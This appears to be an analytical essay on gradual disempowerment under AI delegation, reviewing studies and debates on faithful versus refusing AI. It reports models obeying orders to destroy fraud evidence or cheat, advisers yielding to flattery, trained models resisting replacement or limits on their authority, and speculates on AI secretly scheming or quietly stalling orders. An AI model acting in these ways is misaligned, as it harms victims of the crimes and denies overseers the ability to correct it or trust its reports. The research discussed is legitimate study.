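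*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* models how short-sightedness might affect a government that delegates decisions to artificial general intelligence. In the model, AI systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow dangers. Emergency work takes staff and money away from the agencies that prevent disasters, and those agencies lose their experts. The government then understands less, so it delegates more to AI and becomes even less able to question AI's decisions.

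The model calls this ability C. It changes from one year to the next according to

C_next = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

D is the share of decisions the government delegates, from 0 to 1. It rises as crises attract more attention and as C falls. U is 1 in years when officials don't use their own judgment and 0 in years when they do. When D and U are both 1, the government loses 17 per cent of its remaining ability each year.

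Sahoo found that the loss would become irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other loss rates. He treated this outcome as robust because it occurred in every case. But his equation includes only losses and no way for the government to rebuild its ability, so no choice of loss rates could have led to a recovery.

If the equation included enough training of new staff each year to restore 5 per cent of the government's original ability, C would settle at about 29 per cent even with full delegation and no use of human judgment. The loss would be serious but not complete. The equation does not cover whether a government would keep paying for the training, which is a political question.

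The model also takes the pull of crises as given. Sahoo acknowledged that this leaves out people who deliberately stir up outrage. The model doesn't include elections between patient and impatient officials either, so we can't use it to predict which kind would win. It describes what happens to a government if attention to crises already dominates its decisions.

As evidence, Sahoo reported that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. He described this as a fall from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because the government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. Even if the dollar figures are correct, the fall could have other causes, such as the spending caps Congress passed in 2011. It is also weak evidence about the effects of delegating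 decisions to AI, since the federal government had hardly begun to do that.

It is still plausible that crises crowd out prevention, because voters rarely notice when prevention works. If officials delegated flood planning to a faithful AI, their own staff might forget how to do the work, but the government could still get good plans by asking the AI for them. The danger would be that nobody asked, because an official who wanted visible results before an election could use the AI's considerable skill to organise faster relief instead.

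## What is lost when employees who could refuse are replaced

An official who wants visible results before an election usually needs other people to produce them, and those people may not cooperate fully. An engineer may keep inspecting levees that no minister has asked about, and a statistician may refuse to leave embarrassing figures out of a report. Kulveit and colleagues feared a government that could do without officials and soldiers who might refuse its orders, but ordinary disobedience also matters in hospitals and factories. If staff soften the effects of their superiors' targets, replacing them with AI that follows orders faithfully could speed up the shift toward measurable results without anyone at the top becoming more short-sighted.

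### How staff soften a bad target

Some employees refuse openly, like an accountant who won't backdate an invoice. Others report what they have seen to an auditor, a regulator or a newspaper. Probably many more delay, by asking for the order in writing or leaving it at the bottom of the pile until their manager has moved on. Staff also do useful work that nobody requested and nobody measures.

Suppose that Anna, who wants only quick fixes, employs mechanics who take pride in their work and quietly spend 20 of every 100 hours on lasting repairs. Their 80 hours of quick fixes prevent 240 hours of stoppages this year. Their repairs prevent another 20 this year and 80 next year. Robots under a faithful AI system would spend all 100 hours on quick fixes, which would prevent 300 hours of stoppages this year and none next year. With Anna's weight of 0.4 on next year, the mechanics' work is worth

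260 + 0.4 × 80 = 292

and the robots' work is worth 300. Anna gains 8 by replacing the mechanics, and next year the factory loses 80 hours more than it would have. Her preferences have not changed. The AI system might well warn her about next year, but if she still wanted quick fixes, it would provide them.

An economist who measures losses against what the principal wants would count the mechanics' repairs as a loss from delegation. This is sometimes right. Carla wants lasting repairs, and mechanics who preferred quick, easy jobs would waste her money just as quietly. Staff can delay a good reform as easily as a bad one, and they can hide their own mistakes.

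Unlike the other brakes, reporting can work even if almost everyone keeps silent. If 1,000 employees know about a fraud and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is about 99 per cent. If AI systems do the work and only five executives know, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent.

The swap test would not undo this loss, because it doesn't bring the mechanics back.

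### The die-roll and tax experiments

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues examined what people ask for when another person or a machine will do the cheating, and whether human and machine agents go along with it. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, one of the institutions involved.

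In the basic task, a participant privately observes ten die rolls and reports the results, earning one cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six. Earlier research found that cheating in this task predicts real behaviour such as fare-dodging and deceptive selling. In one experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them, which they instructed in one of three ways.

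| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose the examples from which the machine would learn | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues attributed this to the discomfort of seeing oneself as a cheat. Someone who tells a machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1 has to know they are asking for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. People may also have taken the dial as permission to cheat, since the researchers offered profit as a setting. But managers give one another the same permission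 whenever they set a goal without asking how anyone will reach it.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine agent. They recruited 975 others as the human agents, who earned a bonus for following the instructions. People did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. Both kinds of agent followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. When the instructions were to cheat fully, 42 per cent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023.

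Cheating in the tax experiment meant less money for the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35 per cent tax on it would go to the charity. Human agents complied with 26 per cent of the requests for full cheating and GPT-4 with 61 per cent. In this experiment, people did request slightly more cheating from machines. On average they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human to declare 85.0 per cent.

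This comes close to a controlled test of what happens when the orders stay the same and only the agent changes. The gap remained even when human agents received the instructions meant for machines and machines received those meant for humans. The gap would matter most for schemes that need several people's help. If a scheme needs five clerks and each independently has a 42 per cent chance of cooperating, it succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent if each has a 93 per cent chance. In practice, the choices would not be independent, because clerks watch one another and five copies of one model would tend to respond alike.

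Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models from cheating. They tested a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a reminder that misreporting this particular result is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting it. They put each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's instructions. The ban at the end of the user's instructions worked best. Most of the other warnings reduced cheating without ending it, but in the tax experiment the specific reminder had no clear effect in the standing instructions. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 refused in most cases after any of the six warnings, but three newer models were harder to deter.

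The most effective safeguard is therefore the least practical, because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and forbid it by name, and a manager who wants the cheating has no reason to do so. In a further experiment, people who chose an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

The human agents in these experiments were strangers who lost a small bonus if they refused. They had no boss to face and no job to lose, so employees may comply at a rate well above 42 per cent.

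### Later tests with an employer's orders

The models in the *Nature* study date from 2023 and 2024. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 models available in January 2026, ten times each. The chief executive of a fictional company ordered each model to destroy evidence of fraud and of violence against an employee. Twelve models complied in at least half their runs, including seven that complied every time. Two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI never complied. One of these, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in every run.

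By 2026, whether a model obeyed a criminal order depended heavily on who had made the model. The refusals are harder to interpret than the crimes, because the models might behave differently in a real office. When Rivasseau asked the four models whether they were in a test, two usually said yes, although the question itself may have given the test away.

Bad targets rarely lead to orders as blatant as this. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), by Eric So of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies cases where a competent reviewer could reasonably decide either way. Eight models each read documents from a fictional manufacturer. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but a company expert gave a reassuring explanation. With no stated goal, the models recommended telling the board in 74.4 per cent of runs. When their instructions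 made profit the main objective, that fell to 60.5 per cent, even though the paragraph setting that objective also warned against missing serious risks.

The models identified the risks almost every time, but rated them as less severe when given a profit goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, while two other models became more than 15 percentage points more likely to dismiss the warnings. When the danger was unmistakable, every model flagged it, whatever its goal.

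This is misalignment if the board wants to hear about rising accidents, but an executive who would rather the board didn't hear may be getting what they want. The paper considers the result an alignment failure rather than obedience, partly because a goal of safety produced no matching shift towards caution. That argument is weaker than it looks, since models with no stated goal may already have put safety first when reading accident reports.

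*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) also found that AI agents may treat pressure from a company as permission to ignore legal limits. Messages from employees could lead some compliant agents to break the rules and some rule-breaking agents to follow them again. If that holds outside the laboratory, a few conscientious colleagues can improve how an AI system behaves, and a department without people loses that influence as well.

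### Robodebt and Wells Fargo

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government pursues savings with software that cannot question its instructions. The scheme began in 2015 and was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

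Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job and then claimed benefits, truthfully reporting no wages. The software would average her yearly income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight and count $1,000 as unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits. Unless she could show otherwise, the department would demand money back. An official reading her file could have seen that she had stopped work in December. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme as saying the software had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

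Staff had seen the problem early. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who had reservations in 2014 about putting the policy forward untested. The Canberra Times reported that Colleen Taylor, a front-line officer, wrote to the head of her department in January 2017 to tell her she was being misled about how the scheme worked. Taylor was one of several public servants who told the Royal Commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. Leaders intimidated staff and often saw criticism as a delay, according to SBS.

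The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), summarising the Royal Commission's findings, reports that government lawyers had also warned in 2014 that using averaged income in this way might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The scheme continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful. The government then cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

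The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people, found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four of corruption. One of the two had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

People therefore both resisted and protected the scheme. In the preface to its report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission criticised how far public servants went to oblige ministers who were "on a quest for savings". The Australian Public Service Commission found that almost all the officials whose conduct it examined had failed to challenge the scheme as concerns emerged. The savings fell short of expectations.

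Replacing staff with faithful AI could have made Robodebt better or worse, depending on whose wishes the system served. A system faithful to Cabinet would have told ministers about the legal advice if they wanted to know, but one faithful to the officials who hid the advice would have helped them hide it. The loss is clearer in individual files, where software replaced judgment that might have caught the error.

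Staff at the US bank Wells Fargo did even less to restrain a bad target. Branch employees had demanding targets for the number of products they sold to each customer. In September 2016 the authorities fined the bank $185 million because employees had opened about two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed some 5,300 people over five years for such practices. Nobody can say how many employees refused, since refusing created no fake accounts to count, but those who did found their targets harder to meet and risked their jobs.

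The bank got obedience on this scale without AI. The fair comparison for an AI system is with employees who have rent to pay, and the machines in the *Nature* study look less unusual beside them. Still, the practice came to light partly because some employees talked to the *Los Angeles Times* in 2013. They could report it even though thousands of others complied, and an automated sales department might have had no such employees.

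### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

Developers could try to build some of these checks into AI. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to violate a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny. Threatening to punish the person in charge is a weak safeguard in government, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

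Legal scholars used to imagine translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language and could consult a lawyer in a hard case.

The proposal would hold AI systems only to a duty that the law has long placed on people. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes the argument that agency law, which governs those who act for others, developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise favours loyalty to the principal except where it would break the law. The rules for principals were not designed for an agent that always obeys, as a perfectly obedient AI system would.

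But much of the drift is legal. No law requires Anna to replace a bearing, and a minister may lawfully spend money on relief even when prevention would have done more good. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI system told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find many new loopholes, some of them beyond human comprehension. Existing laws may also miss harms that arise only at great speed or scale. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of large numbers of AI agents learning to evade market manipulation rules written for human traders.

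Robodebt shows how hard it can be to know what the law is. A law-following system given the 2014 advice might have refused to start. But by 2017 the department had new advice supporting the scheme, and the Ombudsman had found that it complied with the law. The Royal Commission later concluded that the new advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. A system that deferred to the latest official opinion would have sent out the demands. One that acted on its own reading of the law would have been right in this case, but only by overruling both the lawyer and the Ombudsman.

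Switching to purely faithful AI systems would also remove law-following ones, since they are not purely faithful. In Rivasseau's experiment, if faithful models had replaced the four that protected the evidence, they would have served the chief executive and hidden the crime. The switch could therefore increase the drift where today's AI systems already refuse harmful orders.

### AI systems that report wrongdoing

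Refusing leaves the principal free to find someone else, but reporting can stop the wrongdoing. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents in some roles have a duty to report evidence of severe wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them. They oppose what they call "random snitching", such as an AI system emailing an authority or posting on social media on its own initiative. The agent should normally report to the organisation's compliance staff first. If the staff fail to act, the report can go to an independent auditor and then to a regulator. In urgent cases the agent could skip the first step.

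Some websites use software that asks visitors for consent to collect their data, but collect it even when visitors refuse. A reporting system could alert the company and, if nothing changed, an auditor and eventually the users and regulators. Companies have little reason to build one because it would cost money, weaken their advantage over users who can't see what happens to their data, and give attackers a new way to extract secrets.

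False reports are a serious danger because AI systems review so many cases. An employee can also wrongly suspect a colleague, but judges far fewer cases and so makes far fewer false accusations. Suppose a system reviews a million business records a year, and 100 of them show a serious crime. If it detects 90 per cent of the crimes and wrongly reports only 0.5 per cent of the innocent records, it will send about 90 correct reports and 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its reports will be right.

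Slavkovik and colleagues want someone to check each report against the evidence before treating it as whistleblowing, and to restrict access to the material. They would handle disclosures about users separately, with very strong protection for privacy at home. It is unclear who would be liable if an AI system wrongly exposed confidential information.

Their ladder is much safer than letting an AI system decide whom to tell, but it depends on the people at each step. At Robodebt, internal warnings had no effect. The Ombudsman, a step further up, received the 2014 legal advice without the instructions the lawyers had based it on, and the Royal Commission found that officials had withheld those instructions deliberately. An AI system that sent the Ombudsman the complete file might have prevented that deception. One that reported only to the department would have been ignored, as Colleen Taylor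 was.

### Refusing orders without resisting correction

An AI system that trusts its own judgment enough to refuse an order might also refuse to be corrected. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested this by training language models on three sets of principles. The "virtuous" principles drew on Aristotle's ethics and stressed honesty and justice, but also autonomy and self-worth. The "subordinate" principles stressed accepting human authority and an assigned function. The third set was a generic instruction to be helpful and harmless.

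The researchers measured how readily the models helped with misconduct such as cybercrime, and how often they endorsed statements about seeking power or escaping human control. They also placed larger models in simulated workplaces where staff planned to replace the AI system or limit its authority, and observed whether it fought the decision. The subordinate models resisted people least and were the easiest to use for harm. The virtuous models were much harder to misuse but resisted people more.

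This is good evidence that training for general obedience has a downside, but it doesn't show that refusal has to come with resistance to human control. The virtuous principles included a strong sense of self-worth, so it is not surprising that these models resisted when someone tried to replace them. Among the smallest models, the generic ones were about as hard to misuse as the virtuous ones, yet endorsed fewer of the statements about power and independence. A developer might do better by training a model to decline illegal work openly while accepting that people may overrule, retrain or replace it. Del Pinal and colleagues did not test that combination.

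Developers have least reason to copy the human habit of quiet delay. A system that pretended to work on a bad order while letting it lapse would be deceiving whoever it works for, and it would be hard to tell from a system with its own aims. The mechanics' unrequested repairs raise the same problem on a smaller scale. An honest system could ask Anna for 20 hours to spend on repairs, but she would say no.

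Open refusal is much safer, but it concentrates a power that employees hold separately. A bank with 10,000 clerks has 10,000 people who might refuse different things, and some of them will be wrong. If copies of one model do the work, its developer decides what they all refuse, and a single update can change that in every branch overnight.

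## Whether AI advisers would make principals look further ahead

An AI system that carries out every order can still tell its principal what the order will lead to. Some researchers think such warnings would prevent the worst outcomes. In reply to Critch's production web scenario, Carl Shulman argued that if AI systems are faithful enough not to lie blatantly about a coming catastrophe, very capable advisers will warn the governments of the major powers about the consequences of uncontrolled competition, including the leaders' own deaths. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons.

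Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applied the argument to a gradual loss of control. He expects people to ask AI systems what would happen under various ways of running a government or company, and to reject any that the systems predict would leave humans with no power. This doesn't require leaders to be patient or kind, because shareholders, board members and ministers want to keep their power. Shulman also expects advisers to help with ordinary policy. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he discussed how trustworthy AI advisers could transform government and the many ways they could have helped the world avoid COVID-19.

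A warning changes what a principal does only if the principal asks, the adviser knows the answer, the adviser gives it honestly, the principal believes it, and the principal is in a position to act on it. If each of these five conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about 33 per cent of the time. The real chance could be higher, since a principal who asks is also more likely to believe the answer.

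### Whether principals ask

Greenblatt found it hard to imagine a world with faithful AI in which powerful people never asked where they were heading. He accepted that institutions might mislead many people, but he didn't believe that the people running an organisation would let it delude them before they had asked for any advice.

Principals may still ask their advisers the wrong question. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* gave the example of US officials who restricted COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. Any competent adviser would have objected if asked whether to make testing illegal, but nobody needs an adviser to answer that. The commenter suspected that junior officials asked what the standard procedure was, and senior ones asked which decision was least likely to backfire on them. Correct answers to both questions could have left the restrictions in place.

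The commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI system that serves people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. For example, Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela, imposed price controls even though he could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that the controls would hurt the country. It is unclear why he would have treated an AI system's advice differently.

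A good adviser would raise important matters without being asked, as OpenAI wants its models to do when a user is likely to regret something. Christiano asked why a faithful chief executive in Critch's story would not meet with the board and explain what was going wrong. Critch answered that the board had already told it to act without such meetings so the company could keep up with its rivals. That explains why the board would not review every decision, but the board could still read a one-page warning that the company was about to destroy the air supply.

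Some principals would rather not know whether their decisions will cause harm later. An executive who asks in writing whether a product will harm people in ten years can't later claim that nobody could have foreseen it. In the die-roll experiments, people cheated most when they could turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to a machine. A principal who prefers not to know could tell an adviser to consider only this quarter's figures, and a faithful adviser would do so.

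Kulveit has noticed something similar among AI risk researchers. In an essay about his conversations on gradual disempowerment, he described a "flinch", in which clever people follow the argument for a while and then turn to a more familiar danger or a technical detail of the economics. One researcher replied that this was partly true of him. He had many ideas about technical alignment and none about gradual disempowerment, so he was tempted to dismiss gradual disempowerment as a problem. If experts avoid a question because they don't know what to do about the answer, busy ministers may do the same. But the evidence is only anecdotal, and someone who changes the subject because the argument seems weak can look just like someone who flinches.

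Kulveit also asked who would be able to get such advice, since companies and governments will probably decide whom the most capable AI systems serve. He imagined an ordinary person asking one of these systems about the future. It politely confirms that people are losing control and that only massive reform of the government would help. But it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and the government's own AI systems are watching, so it offers mental health tips instead. The joke is a good argument against relying on advice to ordinary citizens, but a weaker objection to Greenblatt's argument, which requires only that some of the people in charge get honest answers.

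### What an adviser could know

Many important political questions are matters of opinion because nobody can show whose judgment is best. Shulman hopes researchers will be able to show which AI models have better judgment than any human and give consistently trustworthy advice. Society could then agree on answers, or at least best guesses, to many more questions.

Forecasting contests are one way to demonstrate judgment. The organisers ask about future events and score the answers once the outcomes are known. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a contest between language models and people with outstanding records, reported that the people were still ahead. If the trend continued, the models would catch up around the end of 2026, so the best ones may be about level by now. But the contest had then been running for little more than a year, so the institute could not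 have scored forecasts of events further ahead than that.

An adviser that answers 100 questions a month about the following month has a record of 1,200 answers after a year. If the questions are about the next ten years, it has no record until the ten years are over, and by then a newer model will have replaced it. This matters because drift takes decades. Researchers could get long-term results at once by training a model only on texts written before 1990 and asking it about 2010. Even so, success at predicting a world run by people might not carry over to one run largely by AI.

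Warnings are harder to score than ordinary forecasts, because a good warning may prevent the event it describes. Suppose an adviser tells a mayor that a levee will fail within ten years unless the city repairs it. If the city repairs it and there is no flood, nobody can tell whether the adviser was right. Voters already fail to reward preparation because they never see the damage it prevents, and they could dismiss a good adviser as an alarmist for the same reason.

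A participant in the debate about *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that AI systems might be excellent at most work but poor at foreseeing slow social problems. Companies will pay for skills they can train and sell, and this one is hard to train because there are few clear examples to learn from. Others see little point in worrying about the problem now, because if advanced AI can't foresee it, people can't either. But even if they can't, people could still put more effort into training this skill, or avoid irreversible decisions while they lack it.

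Shulman debated a more dangerous version of this gap under Critch's post. Another commenter imagined countries that hand military decisions to AI systems that are faithful but less competent at making them than everyone believes. Each system recommends threatening immediate retaliation and sincerely assures its leaders that this will keep the peace. Then something triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop, even though no one lied or knowingly took a huge risk.

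Shulman thought that an AI system powerful enough to be given such authority would not be terrible at forecasting the danger. The commenter was less sure that leaders would notice if it was. They might assume that a system that outperforms people in many fields must also do so in this one, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Shulman's reply is persuasive if AI systems get better at forecasting war as they get better at fighting it. But a general can test a system's tactics in exercises every week, while only a crisis really tests its judgment about when a threat leads to war.

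### Whether the adviser stays honest

An adviser might know the right answer and still give a more welcome one. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested how well language models support a user's long-term goals. Their benchmark, GoalPref-Bench, has 250 scenarios in which a user's strong immediate preference conflicts with a genuine long-term goal. For example, a user wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts to building up gradually.

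One copy of the model Qwen3 235B played the adviser and argued for the long-term goal. A second copy played the user and argued back for ten rounds. After every round, another model judged whether the adviser still supported the goal.

With each round, the odds that the adviser would side with the immediate preference rose by a factor of about 1.4. At that rate, a 5 per cent chance in the first round would become about 55 per cent by the tenth. Giving the adviser a description of the user's background and personality made no clear difference. But when the user also backed up the objections with personal experiences, the odds that it would side with the immediate preference were about 4.6 times as high.

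The adviser may sometimes have been right to give way. If a user says they have always got bored with gradual training and quit, that is a good reason to change the plan, and the instructions allowed the adviser to reconsider. Kelley and Riedl also used simulated users and tested only one model in these long exchanges. Still, the adviser gave way more as the rounds went on even when the user offered no personal experience, so a stubborn principal may be able to get the advice they want just by arguing longer.

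The results for single answers were more encouraging. The researchers gave nine models 250 requests for personal advice, with and without a description of the user. With the description, most models were warmer and less direct, but also more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem. The judge found the personalised answer more accepting of the user's view in only 27 per cent of comparisons, against the 50 per cent expected if the description had no effect. But in debates, a description of the user made the models more open to the user's opinion, especially if the user seemed to like validation.

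An adviser might therefore answer candidly when a minister asks once, but gradually give in to one who argues with it every morning. The minister might also misread a candid answer. Kelley and Riedl warned that people may take warm, hesitant language as agreement when a careful reading would show that the adviser disagrees.

In a 2026 study, Anthropic researchers looked for this kind of harm among real users by searching 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were much more common in areas such as relationships. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of severe cases among them.

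Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm. They may have been rating the warmth or speed of the help, so the finding doesn't prove they wanted to be misled. But a developer who kept the advisers with the best ratings would tend to keep the more harmful ones, and training on approval is known to encourage flattery.

An AI system might also deceive its principal for reasons of its own. One commenter, who otherwise expected people to stay in control, guessed there was a 20 per cent chance that AI systems able to replace humans would secretly scheme against them. He put the chance of serious lying without scheming at about 10 per cent, even if developers made some effort to prevent it. These guesses leave about a 72 per cent chance of avoiding both. The swap test would remove this danger, because a faithful system doesn't scheme, but it would not remove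 flattery that the principal wants.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recalled that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions. The courtiers would probably have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered them, but there weren't any. The commenter concluded hopefully that, with AI, even poorly funded defenders of humanity could produce content as engaging as anyone else's. The example is more worrying when applied to advisers. Rulers have sometimes had to put up with candid advisers because clever people were scarce, but with AI they can have advisers who are both brilliant and agreeable.

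### Whether the principal believes the advice

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An adviser this persuasive might make a distant danger feel real where scientists and civil servants have failed.

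But the same skill works for any message. A company that wants to keep selling a harmful product can use AI to argue that the danger is exaggerated, and an official can use it to explain why the long hospital cases should wait. If both sides are equally persuasive, the principal is about as well off as before. If the short-sighted side has more money or a more welcome message, the principal may be worse off. Persuasive power helps only if it makes true claims easier to defend than false ones, and measuring donations to a charity doesn't test whether it does.

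A principal needs a good reason to trust one adviser over another, and Bruno had none when he chose between vendors. Suppose an honest adviser predicts trouble in twenty years and a flatterer predicts none. If both are right about next month's sales, a principal who judges them by results has no reason to prefer the honest one.

Davidson based his strongest case against his own view on this. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival parts of the world, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt and sell their systems. These systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully faithful and quietly use resources for worthless ends. People who deploy them get ahead of others, even though humanity as a whole loses. To justify this, people start saying they don't care what happens in twenty years.

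Most of them also choose AI advisers that play down the losses. These advisers seem reliable because they are accurate about things people can check. Rigorous studies show that the advisers mislead people about the future, but their users ignore the studies. The minority who keep using truthful advisers are reluctant to deploy the other systems or start AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Some developers stop offering candid advice on certain topics because it makes them look bad.

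In this story, short-termism causes harm, but it also results from competition. People stop caring about the future because caring has come to put them at a disadvantage against their competitors, and they then choose advisers who agree with them. More accurate advice would not help much, because they would switch to a different adviser.

Davidson found the scenario coherent but doubted that anything so extreme would happen. Radical cultural change often happens when an older generation dies, and he expected people to live much longer. He also thought that power would be in fewer hands, which would make it easier to agree on a way out. For a version in which alignment was solved, he added that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this honesty might well extend to things they can't check.

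That last hope is doubtful, because training can produce a system that is honest with some people and not with others. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few users who rewarded such encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training could presumably also produce a system that is honest about next month and evasive about the next twenty years, particularly if users reward accuracy about the first and reassurance about the second.

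### Whether the principal can afford to act

A leader who asks an AI adviser, gets an honest answer and believes it could still lose the race by stopping to consult people, as in the two-team model. Greenblatt replied that he didn't expect people to approve each decision. They could let a faithful AI system run the organisation and ask only now and then whether they were about to lose control of it. This answers the objection about speed well, but the commenter who proposed the two-team model also thought that leaders who changed course would struggle to stay in power, while those who felt powerful as they handed over more and more decisions would do well.

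The dispute depends partly on how many leaders have to act. If each of ten leaders independently had a 33 per cent chance of heeding a warning, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one would heed it is about 98 per cent, while the chance that all ten would is about one in 70,000. Greenblatt argued that ordinary selfishness would be enough to keep some humans in power even without coordination, so on his view a few prudent leaders could protect themselves. But if the disaster comes from a race that continues as long as anyone keeps competing, nearly everyone has to stop. Greenblatt acknowledged that such a race could in principle leave all humans with almost nothing, but he had not seen a plausible account of how it would happen.

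Advisers could make it easier for leaders to stop together. Davidson noted that the leaders of the main states and AI companies would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain because cheaters can expect retaliation. AI could also help them find a deal. But in his opposing scenario, a deal would be hard to enforce. Before relying on a promise from another country's AI system, a country would want its own AI to examine that system's code and training data. The other country would fear that the inspector would pass its secrets home, so it would refuse unless it had already verified the inspector, which would require the same access in return.

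Shulman expected leaders to treat a fatal AI race as they have treated nuclear war, which the great powers have so far avoided. One critic thought climate change was a better comparison. For decades, governments have asked scientists about it and received detailed, candid reports. Most claimed to believe the scientists, but governments have still done too little. A nuclear war could kill leaders and their families the same day, while much of the harm from climate change falls on other people after the leaders have left office.

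By that standard, drift is usually closer to climate change. In Davidson's opposing scenario, the elite survive but fail to use a vast future for anything worthwhile. This makes the scenario more plausible, because they have little selfish reason to stop. Critch also imagined the shift happening in steps too small to make rival leaders negotiate. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger against a war or a lack of oxygen than against decades in which hospitals, schools and police forces pursue their statistics.

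Kulveit's view that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them also counts against the hopeful argument. A prime minister may believe a warning but still have to persuade a party, a treasury and a civil service that all gain from the present course. Kulveit's essay compared many replies to *Gradual Disempowerment* to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem is always under a different shell. Some replies rely on the state to redistribute wealth if people lose economic power, others on culture and democratic values to restrain the state if it stops listening, and others on the economy or the state to correct culture if it goes wrong. He thought each reply was reasonable by itself but overlooked that all three systems would be losing their need for people at once.

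Kulveit thought the appeal to future AI advisers made a related mistake, because it treats the advisers as separate from these systems. He argued that by the time very capable advisers exist, weaker AI will already have made people less important to the institutions that build them and changed what those institutions reward. He admitted that gradual disempowerment might be just another problem that better thinking can solve. Even so, advice will probably do the most good if people get it while they still have the power to use it.

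### Ignorance, weak will and reward

Good advice would help most when a principal neglects the future out of ignorance. Bruno gave a vendor with poor figures a one in three chance of making lasting repairs, and needed that chance to be about 56 per cent to keep its system. If an adviser who is right four times out of five inspected the work and confirmed the vendor's story, the chance would rise to 67 per cent, and Bruno would keep the system that makes repairs. The adviser would need to be right only about 71 per cent of the time to change Bruno's decision, so it could help long before it was superhuman, provided that Bruno knew how reliable it was.

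Bruno's question also avoids most of the difficulties with long-range forecasting, because the adviser only has to judge whether somebody has replaced a bearing, not predict the state of the world in twenty years. An honest adviser could tell voters how much damage a levee prevents, and could correct legislators who wrongly believe that the public cares more about relief, because the information they lack already exists.

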